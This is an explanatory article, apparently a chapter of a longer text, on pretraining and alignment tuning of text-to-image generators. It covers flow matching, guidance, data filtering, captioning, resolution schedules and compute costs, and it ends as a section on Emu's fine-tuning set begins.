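# Pretraining and alignment tuning of text-to-image models

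## What pretraining and alignment tuning each do

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers build such models in two phases. In pretraining, the network is trained on an enormous number of captioned images and learns to produce pictures that resemble them. The result is called the base model. In alignment tuning, also called post-training, developers adjust the base model so that its pictures show what people asked for and look the way people like. This phase is shorter than pretraining. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists 950,000 steps of pretraining at rising resolutions, then 10,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on a small set of selected images. A round of reinforcement learning follows.

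### The parts of a generator

Like most current generators, Qwen-Image-2.0 has three parts. One is the prompt encoder, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). It turns a prompt of up to about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) into vectors. Its weights stay fixed while the rest of the model trains.

The image autoencoder has two networks. One compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the other restores the picture from it. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 numbers per grid cell. A 1024 by 1024 pixel picture, with about 3.1 million colour values, becomes a 64 by 64 grid of about 262,000 numbers, a twelfth as many. Later tuning of the generator cannot bring back detail that the autoencoder fails to restore. Small print is the most easily lost, so the Qwen team trained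 the autoencoder on documents, slides and posters as well as photographs.

The denoising transformer sits between these two and does the generating. It takes a noisy latent and the encoded prompt, and predicts how to make the latent less noisy. The prompt and picture form one sequence, so each cell of the picture can use information from every word and every other cell.

Stable Diffusion, the 2022 model used in much early alignment work, had the same three parts in older forms. Its text encoder read at most 77 tokens, and it had a convolutional network in place of the transformer, according to *Multimodal Foundation Models*, a survey from Microsoft (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2023).

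### Flow matching and guidance

The transformer learns by flow matching. Take the latent $x_0$ of a training image, draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t=0$ this is the clean image and at $t=1$ pure noise. As $t$ grows, the mixture moves along a straight line with the constant velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. The network $v_\theta$ sees the mixture, the timestep $t$ and the caption $c$, and has to guess that velocity. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, give the loss as the squared error of the guess, averaged over images, noise and timesteps:

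$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \big\|^2 .$$

To generate an image, one starts from fresh noise at $t=1$ and walks back to $t=0$ in small steps, $x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. (Some papers put the noise at $t=0$ and the image at $t=1$, which flips the sign of the velocity.)

Sampling takes many small steps because a single full step from pure noise would produce a blur. Many images could have gone into a given noisy mixture, and the guess with the lowest squared error is the average over all of them. At $t=1$ the mixture holds no trace of any image, so the best guess points at the mean of every training image with that caption. Small steps let a partial picture form, which narrows down what the rest can be. Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 steps before its developers compress it for speed, and *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), a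 study of multimodal pretraining, uses 25.

Sampling in this plain way tends to give pictures that fit the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2022. During training, developers blank out the caption for a share of the examples (10% in both of the systems just mentioned), so that the same network also learns a prediction without a prompt, $v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$. Each generation step then uses

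$$\hat v = v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\,\big].$$

Setting $w=1$ gives the ordinary prediction, and $w=3$ triples the difference that the prompt makes. *Beyond Language Modeling* reports a guidance scale of 3.0. Guidance requires a second pass through the network at every step, and images for the same prompt become more alike as $w$ rises. So even before any alignment tuning, developers give up some variety to make images follow the prompt more closely.

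Autoregressive generators instead represent an image as a sequence of discrete tokens from a fixed codebook and predict these one after another, as a language model predicts words. Some predict a coarse version of the image first and then finer ones, rather than working along the rows. In hybrids, an autoregressive part plans the image and a diffusion or flow part renders it. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) judge that autoregressive models are easier than denoising models to train by reinforcement learning but harder to compress into a few fast steps. They call this trade-off unsolved.

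### What the loss leaves out

Flow matching trains a network only to match the training images that go with a caption. A network that did this perfectly would reproduce the whole collection in its original proportions, including badly lit snapshots and clumsy graphics. A dull photograph affects the weights as much as a fine one. Developers do filter the collection, but the filter reflects somebody's taste, which is applied outside the loss.

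Pretraining also teaches the model only weakly to follow the prompt. The network learns to use the caption because it helps predict the velocity, but the error is averaged over the whole latent. If the prompt asks for four tigers and the prediction leads to three, the mistake may add no more to the error than a wrong texture in the grass. Li and colleagues argue that training on image-text pairs encourages images to match the prompt but doesn't enforce it. They list missing objects, colours on the wrong object and wrong counts as the usual failures with complicated prompts.

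Some early numbers show how uneven this was. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, had people label images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 as good or bad matches to simple prompts. The labellers accepted about 70% of the images where the prompt specified a colour and 34% where it specified a number of objects. (The paper describes the dataset as balanced between the two labels, so the figures are better for ranking the tasks than for reading off a failure rate.)

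Models have improved much since then, but the gap remains. Xu and colleagues still gave it as their reason for using reinforcement learning in 2026, and their result is one measure of its size. In a public arena where people compare two images made from the same prompt, reinforcement learning raised the model's Elo rating by 78 points, to 1193. By the Elo formula, people would choose the tuned model over the earlier version about 61% of the time. This gain is clear but modest, and most of the images' quality was already present before reinforcement learning.

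### The sequence borrowed from language models

Language models had the same problem first, because predicting the next token of web text teaches a model to sound like the web. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Finally, people judge its outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgments and use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well. Li and colleagues drew the parallel with image models explicitly. Image models are trained first with flow matching on captioned images, then with SFT on selected images, and finally on human judgments, either through a reward model or directly on pairs of a better and a worse image, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO).

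Fine-tuning does a somewhat different job in image models than in language models. A pretrained language model continues the user's text instead of answering it, so fine-tuning has to teach it to answer. A pretrained image model already returns a picture when given a prompt, so fine-tuning mostly narrows the range of pictures it returns. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* accordingly gives aesthetic quality as the aim of this stage.

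A prompt also has no single correct image. There are endless good ways to render "a dog in the forest", and a rater's choice among them is partly taste. Essays have the same problem, but language-model developers can also use large amounts of mathematics and code with answers that a program can verify. Less of an image can be checked this way, mainly counts, colours, positions and the spelling of words on a sign.

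Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute because it needs rollouts, which are images the model generates for scoring. Each rollout takes tens of passes through the transformer, every pass covers the whole grid, and guidance doubles the number of passes. The image can't be scored until it is finished. A long answer from a language model also takes a lot of compute, but each pass adds one token and reuses stored computation from earlier passes.

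The most technical difference concerns likelihood. A language model assigns an exact probability to every token, and the probability of an answer is their product. Reinforcement learning and preference methods lean on that number all the time, because they work by raising the probability of good outputs and lowering that of bad ones. For a flow model, the probability of a finished image follows from

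$$\log p(x_0) = \log p(x_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\,dt,$$

where $x_1$ is the noise that leads to the image and $\nabla\cdot v_\theta$ measures how much the velocity field spreads neighbouring points apart. Evaluating that spread for a latent with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, at every step of every rollout, is out of the question, so training methods use approximations.

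Ordinary flow sampling is also deterministic. The starting noise fixes the whole path, so there are no choices along the way for an algorithm to encourage or discourage. Xu and colleagues explain that this is an obstacle to applying GRPO, which scores several rollouts for one prompt against each other. The workaround is to add fresh noise at each step in a way that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged and gives each step a simple Gaussian probability. Autoregressive image generators have exact token probabilities from the start, which partly explains why they are easier to train by reinforcement learning.

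### Reward minus distance

For all their differences, most methods of the later stages aim at one objective, or at something close to it. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, write it as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|c)\big).$$

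Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $r(x,c)$ is the reward for image $x$ given prompt $c$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before the tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models produce the same distribution of images and grows as the model in training favours images that the reference model would rarely make. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

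This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(x|c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big).$$

The ideal tuned model reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward. If two images were equally likely before tuning and one scores a point higher, that image becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta=0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore concentrates the output on the images the reward model scores highest, including any it scores highly by mistake. Because the formula multiplies the old probabilities, an image that the reference model could never produce keeps a probability of zero. In this ideal case, pretraining determines which images the model can produce, and alignment tuning changes how often it produces them. Real training only approximates the formula, so this division is not exact, but it gives a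 good first guess about which phase caused a fault.

One can also apply the formula without training the generator, by adding a reward-driven correction to each generation step. Ouyang and colleagues tried two existing ways of doing this with a popular reward model. Weak corrections made no visible difference and strong ones filled the pictures with artefacts, which suggests that optimising too hard for a learned score can damage the images.

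### Where the idea came from

Lee and colleagues were among the first to tune an image model on human feedback, and their method already has most of the usual elements. They generated about 27,500 images from some 2,700 prompts, collected the good-or-bad labels, and trained a small reward model to predict them. Then they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own images with the loss $-r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x|c)$, which gives more weight to images with higher rewards. On its own, this loss is minimized when the new probability is proportional to the old one times $r$, so the result resembles the formula above, with the reward in place of its exponential. Instead of a divergence penalty, they added the ordinary pretraining loss on real images.

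Nine raters judged each comparison with the original model. For half of the tuned model's samples, at least seven of the nine preferred it on prompt adherence. Picture quality fell slightly. By the same seven-vote standard, the original won 15% of comparisons and the tuned model 10%. Some pictures were oversaturated, some repeated the same object, and images for the same prompt sometimes became less varied. Including real images in tuning limited the rise in FID, a measure of distance from real photographs where lower is better. The original model scored 13.97 and the tuned model 16.76, while tuning on the labelled images alone gave 26.59.

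In a side experiment in the same paper, the researchers used the original model without tuning, generated 16 images per prompt and kept the four with the highest reward. By the seven-vote standard, raters preferred these to four random images on adherence in 46% of cases, almost the figure for the tuned model, with no loss of quality. In a direct comparison, the tuned model won on adherence, 20% to 10%, but lost on quality, 3% to 20%. So the original model could already draw most of what people wanted, but not reliably, and tuning removed the need to generate 16 images and select four.

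Later in 2023 Li and colleagues predicted that two-phase training would become routine, with a first phase that uses the usual image-generation loss on large-scale data, followed by an alignment phase with its own data, losses and rewards. They used "alignment" to mean anything that helps a model produce the picture a user intends, including prompt adherence, spatial control (saying where things go), text-based editing, and personalisation, such as drawing the user's own dog. They expected a single tuning stage to cover all four and to teach the model to accept images as well as text as input.

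The two-phase part of the prediction came true. Wu and colleagues describe pretraining followed by SFT and reinforcement learning as the common pipeline of 2026. Tasks have also merged. Of the ten technical reports from 2025 and 2026 that they compared, six present generation and editing in one shared network, whereas a year earlier editing had usually been a separate model. But the merger did not happen in the tuning stage. Qwen-Image-2.0 is trained on editing examples during pretraining, where they make up 10% of the mixture and later 30%, and some of these already involve placing a subject from a reference image in a new picture. In that model at least, editing and personalisation are learned early and at scale, and alignment tuning only refines them.

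### Three meanings of alignment

Since those tasks moved elsewhere, the word "alignment" has narrowed, but it still has several meanings. "Text-image alignment" means prompt adherence, or how fully the picture shows what the prompt describes. "Preference alignment" means agreement with what people like to look at. In discussions of safety, "alignment" means avoiding harmful output, such as sexual images of real people or demeaning stereotypes.

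Prompt adherence and picture quality don't always improve together, as the slip in picture quality in 2023 showed. Xu and colleagues use separate reward models for them. One scores adherence regardless of beauty and caps the score of any image with the wrong objects or the wrong number of them, while another scores lighting, texture and composition.

Avoiding harm conflicts with adherence more directly, because a model that follows every prompt will also follow harmful ones. Li and colleagues listed reducing harmful images among the aims of alignment tuning, but none of the five rewards in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* measures harm. The rewards cover aesthetics, adherence, portraits, editing instructions, and consistency between the source and the edited image. The team instead describes a filter for inappropriate images in the first stage of pretraining.

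## Pretraining: choosing images, writing captions and raising the resolution

A network trained with the flow-matching loss learns to reproduce its training collection, so pretraining begins with deciding what goes into that collection. The raw images come from the web and from licensed or in-house archives, and there are too many for people to review. Developers run them through a series of automatic filters, caption the rest with a vision-language model (VLM), and train on the result at increasing resolutions.

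### Filtering

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* lists eight filters for the first stage, at 256 by 256 pixels. The first two remove corrupted files and images too small for the training resolution. The next two remove duplicates and inappropriate content. A rotation filter corrects or discards sideways images, and an entropy filter removes images with abnormally little or abnormally much information. The seventh filter uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space, close together if they match. It removes images that are far from their own captions in that space. The last filter removes captions that are too short or too long.

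Entropy here measures how evenly an image's pixels spread over the possible brightness values. In *Lens* (2026), a report on a model with 3.8 billion parameters, Microsoft's researchers compute it from the grey levels. If a share $p_i$ of the pixels has grey level $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

The entropy of an image's pixel values is 0 bits for a blank page, 1 bit for a page that is half black and half white pixels, and 8 bits for static in which all 256 levels are equally common. Entropy ignores where the pixels sit, so shuffling a photograph's pixels doesn't change its score. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) describes a complementary check, which is to save the image as a JPEG and count the bytes per pixel. Plain images compress to very few bytes.

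Filters at this stage have to use little compute. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe a first-stage collection on the order of billions of images for a model from the company Krea. They rely mostly on checks that run on CPUs, and they keep any filter that needs a GPU under a billion parameters. They also build filters for particular faults. When their model kept drawing flat-coloured backgrounds and borders, they looked for training images with low entropy or many pure black or white pixels and removed those that caused the fault. For faults that simple statistics can't catch, they prompt a large vision-language model to label a sample of images, then train a small classifier on those labels and run it on the whole collection.

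Filtering gets stricter as the resolution rises. Before training at 1024 pixels, the Qwen team adds a second size check and removes images that are low-quality, unattractive or heavily compressed. At 2048 pixels, it adds only another size check. Krea's team also excludes some good images at low resolution, because pages of dense text and very crowded scenes become illegible at 256 pixels. It adjusts the thresholds as training proceeds.

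### Duplicates and rare subjects

If an image appears a thousand times in the collection, the model trains on it a thousand times, which wastes compute and raises the risk that the model memorises it. The remedy that takes the least compute is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from the file or from the image's coarse pattern of light and dark. Identical codes indicate a duplicate. Lee, Millon and colleagues found that the usual pattern hash, on an 8 by 8 grid, ignores colour and flags too many different images as the same, so they use a 12 by 12 grid and add a colour hash.

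Hashes miss many crops and edits, so developers look for these by comparing feature vectors from a neural network. A billion images make about $5\times10^{17}$ pairs, which is too many to compare. HiDream.ai's *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) first sorts the vectors into 16,000 clusters and then looks for near-duplicates only within each cluster. This misses duplicates that land in different clusters, but it cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 16,000 if the clusters are equal in size. The step removed about 20% of HiDream's candidate images. *Z-Image* instead links each image to its 100 nearest neighbours and looks for tightly connected groups, which takes about eight hours per billion images on eight H800 GPUs.

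After deduplication, common subjects still crowd out rare ones. The Z-Image team gives the example of "squirrel fish", a Chinese dish. A model trained without images of the dish may combine the two words it has learned and draw a squirrel and a fish.

Baidu's team, in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), trained a classifier that sorts images into 10,000 visual categories. They sample each category based on its size and its images' aesthetic scores, but limit how far the largest categories can dominate. Under a square-root rule, for instance, a category with 10,000 times as many images would be sampled 100 times as often. Within a category, they sample images with higher aesthetic scores more often.

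The Krea 2 team derived categories from the data by grouping image vectors into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones. They then sampled across the branches so that small ones stayed represented. A VLM named each cluster based on the images nearest its centre and flagged suspicious clusters, and the team dropped several after human review. However, clustering can miss specific people and things. A particular footballer, for example, shares a cluster with many others and can be missing from the sample even when the cluster is well represented.

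As a separate check, the team therefore ranked the articles of English Wikipedia by PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it, and kept the top 90%. After removing subjects that can't be shown in an image, they had about 5 million concepts, and they searched all their captions for each one. They gave priority to images whose captions mentioned rare concepts. They then searched the finished sample and confirmed that no concept from the original collection was missing. Krea applies the clustering and this check to its midtraining data, the smaller set it uses between pretraining and fine-tuning. The *Z-Image* team uses a similar graph of Wikipedia subjects to set sampling weights, and gives extra weight to subjects that often appear in users' prompts.

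A text search of this kind can find an image of a footballer only if the caption names him, so coverage of rare subjects depends on the captions as much as on the images.

### Captions

Captions on the web rarely describe the picture. According to *Paper Summary #12* (2024), a blog post on OpenAI's work, they usually leave out backgrounds, obvious things such as the sink in a kitchen, the number, position, colour and size of objects, and any visible text. Training on such captions therefore gives a network little data for connecting "three" or "to the left of" with what an image shows.

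Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, suspected that this was why image models ignored parts of their prompts. They trained a captioning model to write long descriptions and relabelled the training images with it. In a preliminary test described by the news site The Decoder, they trained three image models on human captions, short synthetic captions and detailed synthetic captions. OpenAI then trained DALL-E 3 on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones. DALL-E 3 followed prompts correctly 81.0% of the time, against 52.4% for DALL-E 2 and 51.1% for Stable Diffusion, according to figures reproduced by the tutorial site Learn Prompting. The three systems differed in much besides their captions, so captions may not explain the whole gap.

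The *Lens* team has since run a cleaner comparison, training three small generators with identical architectures on the same 130 million images. One was trained with brief captions, one with detailed captions, and one with an equal mix. The detailed captions gave the best score on GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detectors to check counts, colours and positions in images made from 553 templated prompts. The result is stronger because GenEval's prompts look much more like the brief captions than the detailed ones.

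Developers now mostly caption images in three steps. First, a model reads any text in the image. Then a VLM receives the image, the recognised text and any metadata, such as a source description or camera settings, and writes a long caption. Finally, a cheaper language model rewrites this caption at several lengths and in several styles. Krea's team works this way. The *Z-Image* team uses one captioning model for both reading and describing, and reports that reading first prevents it from skipping words on crowded pages. The team considers transcribed text essential for teaching the generator to spell correctly, and keeps it in its original language so that the generator does not learn to draw a translation. The metadata also helps the captioner get names right. One *Z-Image* caption identifies the lake behind a food stall as West Lake in Hangzhou, and the dish as Longjing shrimp.

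The Qwen team varies captions by image type. General captions describe objects, setting, spatial relations and any text. Text captions, used for slides, comics and posters, focus on the wording and layout. Knowledge captions add background that the picture doesn't show. Structured captions set out the entities in a flowchart or diagram and the relations between them, which would be hard to follow in prose.

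Developers disagree about how long captions should be. Krea's team found that long captions speed up training but mixes in short and medium ones throughout, because users write short prompts. The Z-Image team goes further and simulates users' prompts, which mention only one or two things of interest. Lens was trained only on long English captions, averaging 109 words, and by default a language model expands each user's request before it reaches the image generator. Training only on long captions seems to work well with such a rewriter, but without one, users' short prompts are unlike the captions the model was trained on.

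### The resolution schedule

Qwen-Image-2.0 trains at 256, 512, 1024 and 2048 pixels in turn, while Krea 2 and ERNIE-Image stop at 1024. Training starts at low resolution because smaller images need less compute. With an autoencoder that shrinks each side by a factor of 16, a 256-pixel image takes up 256 grid cells and a 1024-pixel image takes up 4,096. Most of the transformer's computation grows in proportion to the number of cells, but attention, which relates every cell to every other, grows with the square of that number. The compute needed to train on one image at 1024 pixels is therefore enough for at least 16 images at 256.

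The network can learn most of what it needs from those small images. The *Z-Image* team says that its model gained most of its visual knowledge, including how to write Chinese characters, in the 256-pixel stage. Lee, Millon and colleagues likewise use most of their compute at low resolution to build basic abilities, and leave fine detail for later.

Z-Image's low-resolution stage took just over half of its pretraining compute, 147,500 of 290,000 GPU-hours (51%). Qwen-Image-2.0's published settings put a clear majority of images at low resolution, but not necessarily most of the compute. The first 700,000 steps, at 256 and 512 pixels, use batches of 32,000 and 16,000 images, for a total of 11 to 22 billion images, counting repeats. The next 250,000 steps, at 512 to 2048 pixels, use batches of 16,000 down to 4,000, for a total of 1 to 4 billion. But each time the resolution doubles, the batch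 halves and the cells per image quadruple, so a step takes at least twice as much compute. Depending on how the team divided the steps among resolutions, either phase could have used more compute.

Lens skips the 256-pixel stage. It trains for 400,000 steps at 512 pixels, then for another 400,000 on a mixture of three sizes, up to 1024, and nine aspect ratios, from 1:2 to 2:1. The model can also generate images in aspect ratios it never trained on, and images with the area of a 1440-pixel square. If this holds for other models, developers can skip the most expensive stage. Lens trained on at most 2.5 billion images, counting repeats, about a fifth of the lowest figure for Qwen-Image-2.0.

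### Shifting the noise

Training also has to change with resolution in how much noise it adds, because a given amount of noise hides less of a large picture than of a small one. Suppose $n$ cells of the latent all have the same value $a$. In the noisy mixture, each cell gives a separate reading of $(1-t)a$ with noise of size $t$. Averaging the readings recovers $a$ with a standard error of

$$\frac{t}{(1-t)\sqrt{n}} .$$

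Doubling the side of the picture quadruples $n$ and halves this error. Keeping the task as hard as before requires doubling $t/(1-t)$, which moves a timestep of 0.5 to 0.67. Without this correction, a network trained at high resolution gets too little training at high noise levels, where it determines the overall composition.

Developers therefore draw more of the training timesteps from the noisy end as resolution rises. They usually use a logit-normal distribution, in which $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$. *Lens* raises $\mu$ linearly from 1.0 for 256 cells to 1.3 for 4,096, which moves the median timestep from 0.73 to 0.79. The calculation above gives a much larger increase of $\log 4$, or about 1.4, for sixteen times as many cells. A smaller shift may be enough because real pictures aren't flat patches, and larger ones contain new detail as well as more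 readings of the same values. The formula is reliable only for the direction of the shift. Krea's team tries a range of training shifts at each resolution and keeps the best, while leaving the schedule for generating images unchanged.

### Choosing the prompt encoder

Developers usually use an already trained language model as the prompt encoder and freeze it. The evidence on how capable this model needs to be is mixed. The *Lens* team tried three sizes of the language model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has 20 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time. They concluded that a stronger encoder speeds up training and improves prompt adherence, and chose GPT-OSS. With GPT-OSS, a generator trained only on English captions could also follow prompts in Chinese and French.

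Krea's team got a less clear result. The older encoder T5-XXL remained very competitive with four newer ones, and the team chose the VLM Qwen3-VL mainly because it accepts images and handles more languages. Both teams use several layers of the encoder instead of only the last. According to Krea, the last layer serves to predict the next word, which isn't what an image generator needs.

Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, question whether the encoder needs training on ordinary text. They trained autoregressive generators from scratch on 100 million captioned images. Using part of a fixed training budget for text without images did not improve the pictures. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 35.3 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A flow-matching generator with a pretrained Qwen3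 encoder scored 41.0 on the same data.

The reported 275-fold saving in compute comes mostly from avoiding the pretraining of Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens of text, but an image developer can download Qwen3 for free. The tests were also run at 256 pixels, and distance from real images is a poor measure of whether a model can follow a long or complicated prompt. The result therefore gives developers little reason to drop a free encoder. It does suggest that detailed captions can teach a generator most of the language it needs for ordinary descriptions, which fits Krea's finding that the choice of encoder matters less than one might expect.

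### Speeding up training

The choice of autoencoder affects how fast the generator learns, and the autoencoder that reconstructs images best isn't always the easiest to learn from. The *Lens* team therefore ignored the usual reconstruction scores and trained a small generator on each candidate. The autoencoder from the open model FLUX.2 did best on both quality and learning speed. Krea's team also saw much faster learning with the FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image autoencoders. Neither team used the older alternatives, and Krea's team found that an autoencoder with up to 32-fold compression per side put a hard limit on fine detail.

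A latent is easier to learn when similar things get similar codes. For Qwen-Image-2.0, the developers trained the autoencoder to match features that carry the image's meaning, strictly at first and more loosely later, when accurate reconstruction mattered more. It compresses each side of the image by a factor of 16, compared with 8 in the earlier Qwen-Image. The two autoencoders reconstruct ordinary photographs equally well, at 33.4 decibels. On images full of text, the new one reaches 32.8 decibels and the old one 36.6, so the new one has about 2.4 times the squared error. The team accepted this loss to make high-resolution training practical.

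Krea's team also uses iREPA, an extra loss that pulls the generator's internal features towards those of a pretrained vision model. They apply it only during the first pass through the 256-pixel data, so that the generator can develop its own features afterwards. They train with 8-bit numbers at 256 and 512 pixels and return to 16-bit from 1024 pixels on. Using 8-bit numbers made the run 15 to 20% faster with very little loss of quality.

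An optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) can learn quickly at first and still do worse over a longer run. In Krea's tests, the newer optimiser Muon initially learned faster than the standard AdamW but then fell behind. Muon beat AdamW over longer runs only after the team stopped using it on the network's first and last layers and changed its momentum term. By then they had no time to use it in their main run.

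### Published costs

Few developers publish the cost of pretraining. Z-Image and Lens are exceptions, and both teams present their models as cheap.

| | *Z-Image* | *Lens* |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 billion | 3.8 billion |
| GPU-hours | 314,000 (H800) | 192,000 (A100) |
| Peak operations per second, per GPU | 989.5 trillion | 312 trillion |
| Hours times peak speed | $1.1\times10^{24}$ operations | $2.2\times10^{23}$ operations |

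The Z-Image team puts its bill at $628,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. The Lens team bases its claim to have used 19.3% of Z-Image's compute on the last row. It acknowledges that this assumes both teams ran their GPUs at the same fraction of peak speed. The Z-Image total also includes 24,000 hours of work after pretraining, and without those the figure is 21%. Z-Image's pretraining also taught the model to edit images. The Lens total leaves out the captions, for which GPT-4.1 wrote about 87 billion words, and the team argues that later models can reuse them. Lens was probably a good deal cheaper to train, but the 19.3% figure is rough.

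These figures also cover only the final run, not the failed attempts a newcomer would have. At the far low end, *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes pretraining on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with about $5.6\times10^{19}$ operations. That is thousands of times less than the figure for Lens in the table, though the two counts aren't strictly comparable because one is a theoretical minimum and the other a hardware maximum.

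### Whether to filter by aesthetic score

An aesthetic score is a model's estimate of how attractive people will find an image. Baidu's ERNIE-Image team uses it to choose which categories and which images the generator trains on most. The team says the scores let it favour cleaner, more informative and more attractive images while keeping a broad range of subjects. The Lens team discards every image below a fixed score, with the stated aim of ensuring data quality.

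Lee, Millon and colleagues object that aesthetic scores build somebody's taste into the model. A scorer may mark down a deliberately blurred photograph, for example. They also argue that a bad image with an accurate caption is useful, because a model that has learned what "overexposed" looks like can be steered away from it. They still use aesthetic scores at higher resolutions to drop images of extremely poor quality, but object to using them to show the model higher-scoring images more often.

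The choice of scorer also matters. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* describes one public scorer that gives disproportionately high scores to AI-generated images and another that gives high scores to amateur snapshots of people dancing in parks. Because of these flaws, Baidu's team built its own scorer from human comparisons. A developer who filters with the first public scorer will unintentionally raise the share of AI-generated images in the collection.

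Krea's position seems better for a general-purpose model. Later tuning can make an attractive style more common, but it can do little with a style the base model never learned. Strict filtering makes more sense for a narrow purpose, such as product photographs, where the missing styles would hardly matter.

### Whether to train on AI-generated images

Krea 2's pretraining data contains no AI-generated images. The team found that even a small proportion of them biases the model's output, and attributes this to their being easier to learn than real images, which in effect limits quality. This makes sense given the loss, because a network that perfectly fits another generator's images will share that generator's faults. The *Z-Image* team also trained a classifier to remove AI-generated images in order to protect quality and physical realism. They warn that models trained on each other's output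 will accumulate errors and become more alike.

Other developers include synthetic images in their training data. The Qwen team adds them from the 512-pixel stage onward to make the data more varied, and Lens uses public synthetic collections. Wu and colleagues list learning from synthetic data as one cause of the field's recent progress.

The disagreement is partly about what "synthetic" means. It can mean the output of another image generator, or text that a program has drawn onto a background. Program-drawn text comes with an exact caption and has none of another generator's characteristic patterns. Lens uses it alongside other synthetic data, and the Qwen team does not specify which kind it adds at 512 pixels. Even Z-Image, which its developers describe as trained purely on real-world data, learned editing partly from image pairs that other models had produced. Z-Image's developers reverse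 some of these pairs, so that the altered image is the input and the real photograph is the target. That seems a sensible compromise, since the model still learns to produce real images.

The published evidence can't settle whether to train on images from other generators. Lens beats Z-Image on GenEval, 0.930 to 0.840, but the Lens figure is from after reinforcement learning, and the two models differ in many other ways. Krea's team gives no numbers for the bias it found. A proper test would train the same model with and without generated images and compare the variety of the results as well as the benchmark scores, because critics mainly predict a loss of variety. Until somebody publishes such a test, a developer who has enough real images is safer leaving generated ones out.

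### Telling a pretraining fault from a tuning fault

The Qwen team has largely automated the decision about which part of the process to repair when a finished model fails at something. Their system collects failures from evaluations, deliberate searches for bad cases and user feedback, and assigns each to one of three repairs. If the model can't draw something because it was trained on too few images of that kind, the system searches the pretraining data to confirm the shortage and gathers new material, which people then review. If the model can draw the subject but its outputs don't match what people want, the system adjusts the rewards used in reinforcement learning. If the model could have drawn the picture but misinterpreted the request, the team improves the module that rewrites prompts. The process repeats after the next round of training.

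A developer without such a system can do much of the sorting by hand. The first thing to try is to rewrite the failed prompt as a long, literal description in the style of the training captions. If that works, the fault is in the wording. If it doesn't, the next step is to generate many images from different starting noise. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each try will succeed at least once in $N$ tries with probability

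$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

At $p=0.05$, the chance of at least one correct image is 56% for 16 images and 96% for 64. If a few of the 64 are right, tuning has something to reinforce. If none are, the true rate is probably below 5%, and pretraining is more likely the cause. Searching the captions can then show whether the subject was ever in the training data. For small print or fine texture, passing a real image through the autoencoder also shows whether the detail survives, since better generator data or better rewards won't restore what the autoencoder loses.

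Unwanted images in the training collection can also cause pretraining to fail. Such images caused the flat backgrounds in Krea's early runs, and adding more data would not have fixed the problem. In such cases, the *Z-Image* team uses the faulty generated image to search its collection for the cluster of training images responsible, then deletes that cluster.

Going back to pretraining is expensive, so developers look for the latest stage at which they can still add what a model lacks. In the experience of Lee, Millon and colleagues, midtraining is usually the last chance to improve text rendering, subject coverage and high-resolution detail.

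## Midtraining and supervised fine-tuning on selected images

Midtraining and SFT use the same flow-matching loss as pretraining and change only the images. Developers go from billions of images in pretraining to a much smaller collection for midtraining, and then to a set small enough for people to look through for SFT. Meta showed in 2023 that this last set can be very small.

### Emu's 2,000 photographs

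Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Emu*, pretrained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 1.1 billion images and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 selected ones. To choose the 2,000, automatic filters first cut billions of candidates to a few hundred million by removing images that were offensive, covered in text, rated low for aesthetics or poorly matched to their captions. The team then reduced these to 200,000 by filtering for size and shape, balancing the subjects and using signals such as the number of likes. Trained annotators cut the set to 20,000, discarding mediocre pictures but keeping anything that might be excellent. Annotators who knew photography then chose the best 2,000, and the team wrote the captions by hand.

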